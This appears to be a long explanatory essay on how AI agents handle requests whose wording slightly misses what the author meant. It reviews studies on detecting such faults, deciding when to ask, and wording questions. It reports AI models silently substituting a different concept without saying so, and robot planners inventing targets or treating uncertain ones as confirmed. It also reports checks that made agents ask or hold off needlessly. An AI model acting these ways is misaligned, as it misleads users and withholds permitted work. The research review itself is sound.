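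An ambiguous phrase is visible in the text, but some faults depend on what the author needed. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on such faults. The main material was 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three of the researchers first agreed on the defects, using seven of INCOSE's criteria for good requirements. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then reviewed the requirements 100 times each, given a description of the problem and of how the device would operate.

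In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the defects and raised false alarms in 11% of the places without a defect. GPT-5 found 47% of the defects but had a false-alarm rate of 24%. The table breaks down the results for Opus 4.7. The published percentages imply the number of defects in each class.

| Criterion | Defects | Median share missed | Median false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 89% | 0% |
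| Necessary | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Right level of detail | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| One requirement per statement | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Follows the style guide | 10 | 50% | 67% |

A near miss counts as an incorrect requirement, so it belongs in the first row. Opus 4.7 found at most one of the nine incorrect requirements in each of its 100 runs. It had a description of the problem to compare them with, so a lack of context does not fully explain the result. Its percentage for unnecessary requirements is worse, but that is much weaker evidence because there was only one such defect.

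Nine defects from one small project is a small sample, and some of them may not be near misses. The prompt covered every criterion at once and gave no worked examples, and Shefa and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what models can do. A model asked only to compare each target with its purpose might do better. But newer models did not always improve on older ones. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the defects, well below GPT-5's share.

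The models did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which engineering students with no training in the field had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the defects in that set, and 97% of its warnings were right. The faults in these requirements were more obvious, which suggests that scores on badly written documents are weak evidence of how well a model would catch a near miss.

Broccia and colleagues found some evidence that people do worse at inspecting requirements with a model's help than alone. They had 34 computer engineering students inspect the requirements for two video games, a week apart, once with ChatGPT and once without. The students looked for nine kinds of warning sign, such as vague pronouns, subjective words and contradictory numbers. Their scores, which combined how many signs they found with how many of their reports were right, were about 8% lower with ChatGPT,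 and the inspections took about as long either way. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true effect could be small or absent.

Students who began without ChatGPT also improved more between the two sessions, by about 12%, compared with 6% or 7% for those who began with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that some students relied on the model's answers instead of reading closely. The experiment did not include near misses, but the same habit could do more harm when a specification is a near miss. The manager knows which customers she wants to reach, and that knowledge goes unused if she lets a model check her request.

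### Silent substitution

Sometimes a model silently replaces a word that does not fit. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, came across this while testing whether models admit when they don't know something. They made up more than 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked 23 models about the remaining terms, using smaller samples for most.

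In one sample, Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6% of the invented terms as real when asked whether the term existed, but 42% when asked what it meant. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, much as "email everyone who cancelled" presupposes that this is the right group to email. An agent therefore has reason to ask itself explicitly whether the target fits the purpose, although the results from Shefa and colleagues show that an explicit question may not be enough.

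In some answers, the model described a different concept from the one in the question. One such answer replaced the invented "deathinducing excitation" with the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the change. Jung and Gonen warn that users are likely to overlook this, but their scoring does not cover such answers. The benchmark therefore shows that models sometimes substitute a neighbor without saying so, but it does not measure how often they do.

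An invented term refers to nothing, so the model has a reason to look for something similar, but "cancelled" gives it no such reason. If an agent silently replaced "cancelled" with "service ended", it might reach the right 900, but the manager would not learn of her mistake and could repeat it in her next request. The same habit would give wrong results when the author had chosen the right word.

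*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, and gave them to six models that plan a robot's actions. The models held back from acting 41% of the time when the named object was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fit the description. Asked for "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, they almost always chose one and went ahead.

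Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have held back but did not. In 964 of them, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets arbitrarily, in 702 it treated an uncertain target as confirmed, and in 430 it made up a target that was not in the scene. These cases are the closest in the study to silent substitution, but the categories do not show how often GPT-5.4 chose a neighbor of the named object.

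On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, held back 18% of the time. Adding a prompt policy on when to hold back raised this to 91%. A model that refused every instruction would have scored 100%, so the result does not show whether the prompt made the model better at recognizing when to hold back or just more likely to refuse. The benchmark also has no category for a near miss, such as when someone asks for the red cup but means the red mug beside it. In that case, the cup is there, it is the only one, and the robot can pick it up.

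## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Once an agent suspects that the manager meant a different group, it can email the people it thinks she meant, ask her, or do other work first. Statisticians matching records in the 1960s faced a similar choice. They solved it by having a computer handle the clear cases and a person handle the uncertain ones.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

Statistical agencies often need to know whether records in two files describe the same person. People change their names, clerks mistype birth dates, and strangers share surnames. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) sets out a rule for deciding.

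A program compares two records field by field and notes which fields agree. It then scores the pattern with a likelihood ratio:

R = P(pattern | same person) / P(pattern | different people).

The program links the records if the score is above an upper threshold and treats them as different people if it is below a lower one. If the score is in between, the program marks a "possible link", and a person decides.

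The agency sets limits on how often the program may link records of different people and how often it may reject records of the same person. These limits determine the thresholds. The program links patterns from the highest score down until the next one would exceed the first limit, and rejects patterns from the lowest score up until the next one would exceed the second. The remaining patterns form the middle band.

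In an invented example, an agency tries to link records that belong to the same person. Surnames agree in 95% of same-person pairs and 1% of different-person pairs. Birth dates agree in 90% of same-person pairs and 0.1% of different-person pairs, and errors in the two fields are independent. The agency tolerates wrongly linking 0.01% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejecting 1% of same-person pairs.

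| Fields that agree | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and birth date | 85.5% | 0.001% | 85,500 | Link |
| Birth date only | 4.5% | 0.099% | 45 | A person decides |
| Surname only | 9.5% | 0.999% | 9.5 | A person decides |
| Neither | 0.5% | 98.901% | 0.005 | No link |

If the agency tolerated wrong links in 0.1% of different-person pairs, the program could also link records that share only a birth date. With loose enough limits, the middle band disappears.

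Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any workable pair of error limits, no other rule using the same comparisons sends fewer cases to a person than theirs. They made this the goal because manual work is expensive, and they doubted that automatic matching was worth much if many cases still needed a person.

The savings can be substantial. *Matching and Record Linkage* (Winkler, 1993) describes how the US Census Bureau removed duplicates from a mailing list of six million farm records, using an improvised rule in 1987 and software based on the Fellegi-Sunter model in 1992. The 1987 figures are scaled to the size of the 1992 list.

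| | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the computer marked as duplicates | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Records sent to clerks | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Further duplicates the clerks found | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Hours of clerks' work | 14,000 | 6,500 |

The clerks found more duplicates in less than half the time, because a larger share of the records they saw were duplicates. The 1992 software also handled typing errors better, so the new rule does not account for all of the improvement.

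An agent can use the same three-way division for the October request. "Same person" becomes "the manager meant the neighbor", and the pattern is whatever clues the agent has. With the invented figures used earlier, a win-back offer is 12 times as likely if she meant "service ended", so the score is 12. A low score would favor acting on her words, a very high one would favor acting on the neighbor and telling her so, and one in between would favor asking her what she meant. A census clerk has to work out the answer from addresses and other records, but the agent can ask the manager directly.

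The score alone is not enough for this decision because it leaves out how common the mistake is. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their rule does not use prior probabilities. The rule also limits error rates over many cases, while the agent is deciding about a single mailing. Fellegi and Sunter suggest considering the losses from each kind of error when setting the limits. For a single request, the agent can compare those losses directly.

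### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer would reduce the expected loss. An agent should ask a question when this amount is greater than the loss caused by asking it.

The earlier estimate put the chance that the manager meant "service ended" at 57%, so the agent's best guess is to email the 900 people whose service ended. Emailing the wrong group would cost the company $6,000 in discounts and goodwill. With a 43% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is about $2,600. The agent should ask the manager instead, because a question would cost only $20 of her time and an answer that settled the matter would remove this loss.

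If the manager has only asked for a draft list that she will review, an error might cost $25 of extra work. The expected loss from guessing is then about $11, less than the cost of asking.

| Task | Cost of an error | Expected loss from the best guess | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the offer | $6,000 | about $2,570 | $20 | Ask |
| Draft a list for review | $25 | about $11 | $20 | Guess, and state the assumption |

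The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" would be wrong in one of them. At these odds, a question is worth asking when an error would cost more than about $47. With $6,000 at stake, it is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess is more than one in 300.

The less likely reading can also be the better one to act on. If emailing the 900 by mistake cost $9,000, while emailing the 1,200 by mistake still cost $6,000, the expected loss would be about $3,860 for emailing the 900 and $3,430 for emailing the 1,200. An agent that could not ask should then follow the manager's words and email the 1,200, even though she probably meant the 900.

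These figures assume that her answer is always right. But she believes that "cancelled" is the correct word, so she may repeat it. Suppose that when she has used the wrong word, she notices only half the time when asked, and the agent follows whatever she answers. The expected loss after asking is then about $1,710. Asking still saves about $860, but a better question would save three times as much.

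In practice, an agent has only rough estimates of these costs and probabilities. That matters little for the mailing, where the expected loss is more than 100 times the cost of asking. The draft list is a closer call, because asking would be slightly better if the question took only $10 of the manager's time.

### The right tool and the wrong record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested what happens when agents must check their target before acting. They wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Most had several plausible targets, such as two people called Alex or several old launch plans. Five language models attempted every task with each of six methods, for 1,800 runs.

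The models picked the right kind of action every time, but under the four methods that told them to act directly, they acted on the wrong record in 24–26% of runs. For example, when asked to reschedule a launch, they often moved an internal meeting about the launch instead.

The other two methods required a check and let the agent ask or hold off. In the simpler one, the agent could act only if its best candidate was sufficiently likely and clearly ahead of the second-best. In the stricter one, it also had to record evidence for its choice. Under both methods, the agents never acted on a wrong record, but they completed far fewer tasks directly.

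| Method | Acted correctly | Acted on the wrong record | Asked or held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Act only if one candidate is clearly ahead | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| Also record evidence for the choice | 26% | 0% | 74% |

Each method had 300 runs, so the simpler check replaced 78 wrong actions and 127 correct ones with 205 questions or refusals to act. If every question had received a useful answer, the agent would have asked 2.6 questions for each wrong action it avoided. At $20 a question, the check would be worthwhile if a wrong action cost more than about $53. It would therefore be worth using before deleting documents, but not before opening them.

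Suresh Babu and Indukuri emphasize that neither check led to unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had no confusing alternatives. By their scoring, only 25 of the 205 cases were truly ambiguous, and in the other 180 the agent already had enough information to identify the target.

The test was small and used tasks designed to provoke this kind of error, so the 24–26% is not an estimate of how often agents choose the wrong record at work. The agents that acted directly were also told not to ask, and some might have asked otherwise.

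The tasks did not include near misses, and the simpler check would probably let one through. Suppose the check requires the top score to be at least 0.8 and at least 0.2 above the next. If two people called Alex scored 0.85 and 0.80, the agent would ask which one the user meant. But if, for the October request, a database column called "cancelled" scored 0.98 and "service ended" scored 0.60, the agent would email the 1,200 without asking. To catch the mistake, the scores would have to measure how well each group fits the whole request, including its purpose, and not just the word.

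### When a late answer loses its value

An agent that decides to ask must also decide when. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different stages of a task. The study used 84 task descriptions with a piece of information removed, and supplied that information when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The agents could not ask for it, so the results measure the value of the answer, not the agents' skill at asking.

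Some tasks lacked information about the goal, meaning what the agent should produce, and others about an input, such as which data to use. The table gives success rates for two of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent received the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
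|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal near the start was almost as good as having it in the request, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Information about inputs helped less at first and lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that almost every step of the agent's work depends on the goal, while only some steps depend on a particular input.

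They also conclude that getting an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than getting none. That was true of some tasks, such as those on MCP-Atlas with a missing input, but in code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little. On the third benchmark, agents usually failed even with complete instructions, so we can learn little from it about timing.

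A near miss is a fault in the goal, so these results favor asking about it early. When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask on the third benchmark, two of them asked, and their first question came around the middle of the task on average. An agent with a near miss might lose even more by waiting, because it has a clear but wrong goal to pursue from the start, though the experiments did not test this.

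In the October mailing, by contrast, nearly all the harm happens when the emails are sent. The agent can write the email and prepare both lists without committing to either group, so an answer about which group to email is almost as useful an hour into this work as at the start. Once the emails go out, the answer is almost useless. An agent on a long task may therefore need to check the goal at the beginning and confirm the details again before any step it cannot undo.

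### Working while waiting for an answer

The manager may not reply at once, especially if several agents are waiting for her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information and may have other work that does not depend on it. In each period, the agent can search company records for it or do the other work. It can also ask the person, and withdraw the question if a search finds the answer first.

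Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. It can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching would take time away from the work. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching first.

In one of their examples, the person is available half the time and a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. Sending a question, having the person answer it, and a period of delay each cost 1 unit, and a search costs 0.1. These are the expected total costs under their model:

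| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work changes which choice is better, but only by a small margin. The company saves a little overall because the task finishes sooner, but the person's chance of having to answer a question rises from 50% to 75%.

For the October request, a search could mean looking up last month's campaign or the company's glossary. Under the model's assumptions, a successful search always gives the right answer, but an old campaign might have had a different purpose. Another assumption is that the agent knows it lacks information. An agent that takes "cancelled" at face value would neither search nor ask.

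When several questions are waiting, the most urgent one should not always come first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being resolved by a search, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. Adding task C, which only the person can resolve, makes it better to answer B first, because the search will probably resolve A in the meantime and leave the person free to answer C.

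One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18–31% less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

A question may cost more than $20 if it delays other work. If the manager supervises ten agents, a question about a draft list may hold up another agent's question about a payment. For the mailing, guessing would be the better choice only if these delays cost more than $2,500.

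### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that when a user's intent is unclear, the model should either give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

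The rules are stricter for agents that take actions. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out "not", the agent should lean toward asking before any potentially harmful action. OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that need care.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a mistake easier to reverse, so the assistant has less need to know exactly which emails the user wants to keep.

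OpenAI also wants the agent and user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including a preference for non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget that the user never mentioned, and asks whether the plan is right. Stating the assumptions lets the user correct them all at once.

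These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the rules on asking. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI still expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

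Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgment. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid losing time to waiting, such as asking a question and continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, and Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

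Both companies' rules broadly agree with the value-of-information calculation. Under either, an agent could draft the list on its best guess but should check a doubtful target before sending the offer. OpenAI puts more weight on agreeing on limits beforehand, and Anthropic on pausing before the dangerous step. Pausing then is enough for a mailing, but a long coding task with the wrong goal may have no single destructive step, and a question near the end would come too late to save most of the work.

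Neither company gives a numerical threshold, and both sets of rules depend on the agent having some reason for doubt. A missing "not" often makes a sentence strange enough to raise doubt, but the manager's sentence is normal. The rules also describe intended behavior, which the models do not always match. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### The case for guessing

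Developers have good reason to let agents act on their best guess more often. Questions interrupt people, and an agent that asks about every detail saves them little work. Models often infer intent correctly. Even on tasks that Suresh Babu and Indukuri designed to cause mistakes, agents that acted directly chose the right record about three-quarters of the time. People may also find it easier to correct a finished draft than to answer an abstract question about what it should contain.

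A high success rate is less reassuring when the agent can't undo its mistakes. Suppose only 1% of mailing requests name the wrong group, and each mistake costs $6,000. Guessing then loses an average of $60 per mailing, three times the $20 cost of asking. The loss also falls partly on customers, who had no chance to check the request. Some losses are permanent, as with many of the damaged files that Zhong and colleagues studied.

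By this reasoning, though, the agent should ask before every mailing, and the manager would soon stop reading the questions. OpenAI warns that needless confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". If the manager caught only one mistake in five, asking before each mailing would save $12 on average and cost $20. The argument for asking about irreversible actions therefore depends on asking rarely and clearly enough that people still pay attention.

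An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by making the action reversible. It could archive files instead of deleting them, or schedule the emails for an hour later so the manager can stop them. The delay would not help much if she were told only that 1,200 emails to "everyone who cancelled in October" were ready to go, because she would see nothing wrong. If she were also told that 600 of the recipients still had service, she would have a reason to stop the mailing.

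## Wording the question

Telling the manager that 600 of the recipients still have service gives her new information to react to. If the agent instead asks, "Did you mean everyone who cancelled in October?", she hears her own request repeated and says yes, because she believes that "cancelled" means "left". The agent has then taken up her time and recorded a misleading confirmation.

### Four ways to ask

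The replies in this table are invented, but they follow from what the manager believes.

| Form | Question | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no confirmation | Should I email everyone who cancelled in October? | "Yes." |
| Open question | Who should get the offer? | "Everyone who cancelled in October." |
| Choice between named candidates | Do you mean customers who switched off renewal in October, customers whose service ended in October, or neither? | "The ones whose service ended", if she sees that the two differ |
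| Distinguishing case | Ana switched off renewal on 10 October but has paid until March. Should she get the offer? | "No, she's still a customer." |

The first two questions let her repeat the wrong word. An open question works better if it asks about the purpose, since an answer like "to get them to come back" points to people who have left. An open question can also bring up a group the agent never listed, such as customers who left because of the price.

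Naming the candidates shows the manager the right term, but she may think both phrases describe the same people and pick the first. Adding the totals, 1,200 and 900, would make the difference harder to miss. The question about Ana avoids the word "cancelled", and the manager only has to decide whether she wants to send a win-back offer to someone in Ana's position.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared ways of finding out what 388 participants wanted. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which were either open-ended, yes-or-no or about concrete edge cases. The participants and the model then separately judged the same new items, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted each person's judgments.

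In a task about which email addresses a website should accept, edge cases were the only type of question that clearly did better than asking nothing. Written descriptions did slightly worse than asking nothing, although this may be chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The rule was a near miss because it was clear and plausible but covered fewer addresses than the participant wanted, and a single example showed the gap. Open questions did particularly well in a task about recommending articles, where the model had to learn a person's general interests.

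### Choosing the case

A case can settle the question only if one candidate group includes the customer and the other does not.

| Customer | Switched off renewal in October | Service ended in October | Customers like this | Does the case separate the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana switched off renewal on 10 October and has paid until March | Yes | No | 600 | Yes |
| Ben switched off renewal in June and lost service on 20 October | No | Yes | 300 | Yes |
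| Cara switched off renewal on 3 October and lost service on 20 October | Yes | Yes | 600 | No |

If the agent picked a customer at random from its list of 1,200, it would have an even chance of picking someone like Cara. The manager would want Cara to get the offer whichever group she had in mind, so the agent couldn't tell from her "yes" which group she meant. Her answer could even do harm if the agent took it as support for the whole list.

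The customer should also be ordinary in every other way. If Ana had recently made an angry complaint, the manager might say no for that reason, and the agent would draw the wrong conclusion about everyone else who still has service.

### Distinguishing inputs and tests

Programmers have used the same idea for years. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that writes small programs from examples of inputs and correct outputs. It finds one program that fits the examples, then searches for a second that also fits but gives a different output for some new input, called a *distinguishing input*. The system gets the right output for that input from an oracle, a source of correct answers, adds it to the examples and repeats the search until it finds no rival program. One use was to decipher malware that had been made deliberately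 hard to read. The malware can act as the oracle in that case, because researchers can run it and see what it does. A person can also act as the oracle, but can make mistakes.

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues designed such questions for people who mostly can't program. Their tool, FlashProg, also let users browse the programs that fit their examples. Mayer reports in his doctoral thesis that users made fewer errors and felt more confident with these two features. This result does not separate the effect of the questions from that of the browsing.

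*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) brought the approach to language models with a tool called TiCoder. A model writes several programs and tests from a description, and the user approves or rejects a test. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of a function that should accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore. Some of the model's programs also accept three words, so TiCoder prompts the user to decide whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards those programs.

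To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass it and how many fail, and calculates

score = smaller count / larger count.

A test scores 1 if it splits the programs evenly and 0 if they all pass it. By this measure, Ana and Ben each score 1 for the two candidate groups, and Cara scores 0.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. Each programmer did one task without tests, one in which they judged finished tests, and one in which they supplied the expected output themselves.

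| Method | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approve or reject a test | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging tests clearly improved accuracy, and both kinds of test reduced mental load. The other differences from working without tests could be due to chance.

In one task, the function had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that gave 3. An agent should therefore ask the manager "Should Ana get the offer?" rather than "I'll include Ana, is that right?", because the second wording invites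 the manager to accept a plausible mistake.

If a user replies wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a test.

TiCoder would probably not detect the problem with the October request. Like repeated database queries, programs written from "cancelled in October" would probably all give the same results, so every test would score 0. The agent has to add "service ended" from its list of neighbors before it can look for a customer like Ana.

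### Combining cases with choices

Working through concrete cases can also be hard. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Socrates that describes a situation in which many candidate programs disagree and asks the user to choose from a few possible outcomes. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but her edit also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and another that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates describes a photo of Alice and two other people, chosen so that the programs would treat them differently, and asks who should stay unblurred, with "none of the above" as one of the options.

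Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to produce the right output for an example. The questions took an average of 48 seconds and the examples 56, although the overall difference in time could be due to chance. The examples were much more demanding than a question about Ana, since some required typing out a table or finding the right people in a crowded photo. The result supports using small cases with ready-made answers, but it is not evidence against concrete cases, because Socrates also asks about particular people.

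Socrates found the right program in all 157 test tasks when the simulated user always answered correctly. But Barnaby and colleagues had made sure the right program was among the candidates. An agent dealing with a near miss has no such guarantee, so it needs to let the user reject all the candidates.

For the October request, the agent could combine the two approaches by asking, "Ana switched off renewal on 10 October but has paid until March. Ben switched it off in June and lost service on 20 October. Should the offer go to Ana, Ben, both, or neither, or are you not sure?"

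| Reply | Group that fits the reply | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ana only | Switched off renewal in October | 1,200 |
| Ben only | Service ended in October | 900 |
| Both | Either happened in October | 1,500 |
| Neither | Both happened in October, or a group the agent has not listed | 600 or unknown |

Asking only about Ana would not distinguish between some of these groups. If the manager said no, she might want all 900 people whose service ended or only the 600 who also switched off renewal that month. Even after asking the longer question, the agent should name the group it has inferred, because other groups could fit the same reply.

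### Questions that people can answer

The manager can say whether Ana should get an offer, but she may not know which date the "cancelled" column holds. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this difference in software repairs and used the results to train CLARITI, a small model that asks questions for a coding agent.

The researchers removed some of the information from reports of software problems. Across 700 of these incomplete reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers estimated how much each type of information mattered using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result by averaging what each factor adds to different combinations of the others. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure received 34% of the credit, details of how to make the repair 18%, software versions and settings 16%, and the expected behavior only about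 10%. The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Expected behavior is the closest of these to an intended target, but its low rank doesn't mean an agent can ignore a doubtful goal. An error message often makes the goal obvious, and the researchers removed information without substituting a wrong goal.

They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do:

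- **Evidence:** "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program failed), but not "What is the middleware execution order?"
- **A precise value:** the Python version in use, but not the "optimal" version.
- **A small amount of material:** a ten-line script that reproduces the problem, but not a description of the whole system.
- **A practical action:** running a test and sharing the output, but not predicting what would happen after a redesign.

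Training rewarded CLARITI for asking answerable questions about the more important types of information, and for avoiding stock questions and questions that the report already answered. The researchers then compared it with GPT-5 on 250 incomplete reports, using a simulated user.

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
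| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5's success to within three problems while asking 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about the failure itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Without the answerability reward, most of the benefit disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless exchanges clutter the material the agent works from.

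By the researchers' measure, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's. A real user might know things that the original report did not mention, or might have forgotten some things that it did mention.

### Questions to clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer conversation about what someone wants, using 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further contact. A project counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

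The researchers tried two of the cheaper models under four conditions:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped the agents a lot, and it helped more when they finished asking before they started to code. The researchers tentatively suggest that agents who asked along the way confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later replies. This is another reason to settle a doubtful goal early.

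The agents also stopped asking questions too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully explained an average of only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request when they stopped. The client was available and willing to answer, but had been told not to volunteer everything it knew. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects.

The client in SWE-Clar was a language model with a complete list of correct requirements, so it could confirm or correct whatever the agent proposed. A second copy of the same model checked the client's replies. The manager has no such list and sincerely believes the wrong word is right, so these results are better evidence about finding missing requirements than about exposing mistaken ones.

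### What can go wrong after the question

The manager may leave a wrong assumption uncorrected. Suppose the agent writes, "I'll take 'cancelled' to mean that they switched off renewal. What discount should I offer?" and she replies, "20%." She has answered only the question about the discount, though the agent might take her reply as agreement with the assumption. If a reply doesn't mention the assumption, the agent should treat it as unconfirmed. Asking about Ana in a separate message makes the question harder to skip.

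Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, compared 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 succeeded with an ordinary simulated user but failed at the same task with a more difficult one. When users left assumptions uncorrected, the failures often involved the agent trusting a user's report without checking it. The study found this association but did not establish that the users' silence caused the failures.

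Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. They may reply vaguely, such as "whatever the system normally does", or give conflicting answers to two cases. They may also guess confidently, and the guess will look like any other answer. Offering "not sure" as an option lets them avoid guessing. If the manager is unsure about both Ana and Ben, the agent can still email the 600 people like Cara, who belong to every group in the table of replies, and hold off on the others until the manager decides.

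An agent can also receive a good answer and fail to use it. In SWE-Clar, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the copies described it wrongly in 2.8–6.4% of cases, depending on the model. For 6.1–7.8% of all requirements, the copy gave the right answer but the agent's software failed the test. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that a program should report an error for badly formed data but accept a valid empty history. But its program converted one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list without reporting an error.

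Asking the agent to restate the reply can expose a misunderstanding, but only checking its work can show that it acted on the reply. If the manager says that Ana should not get the offer, someone can look for Ana on the mailing list. This check is not enough, because an agent could remove her name and still email the other 599 customers in her position. Someone can also check that the list has 900 names instead of 1,200. TiCoder similarly keeps the tests that a user has approved, so that programmers can rerun them after later changes.

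## When the neighbor is written into a reward or a test suite

Developers use automatic test scores both to train AI systems and to check the systems' work. If a score measures a neighbor of what its author wanted, the mistake repeats every time the test runs, and usually nobody is available to answer questions.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward it trains on is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* expresses what the designers want, which they often can't measure directly.

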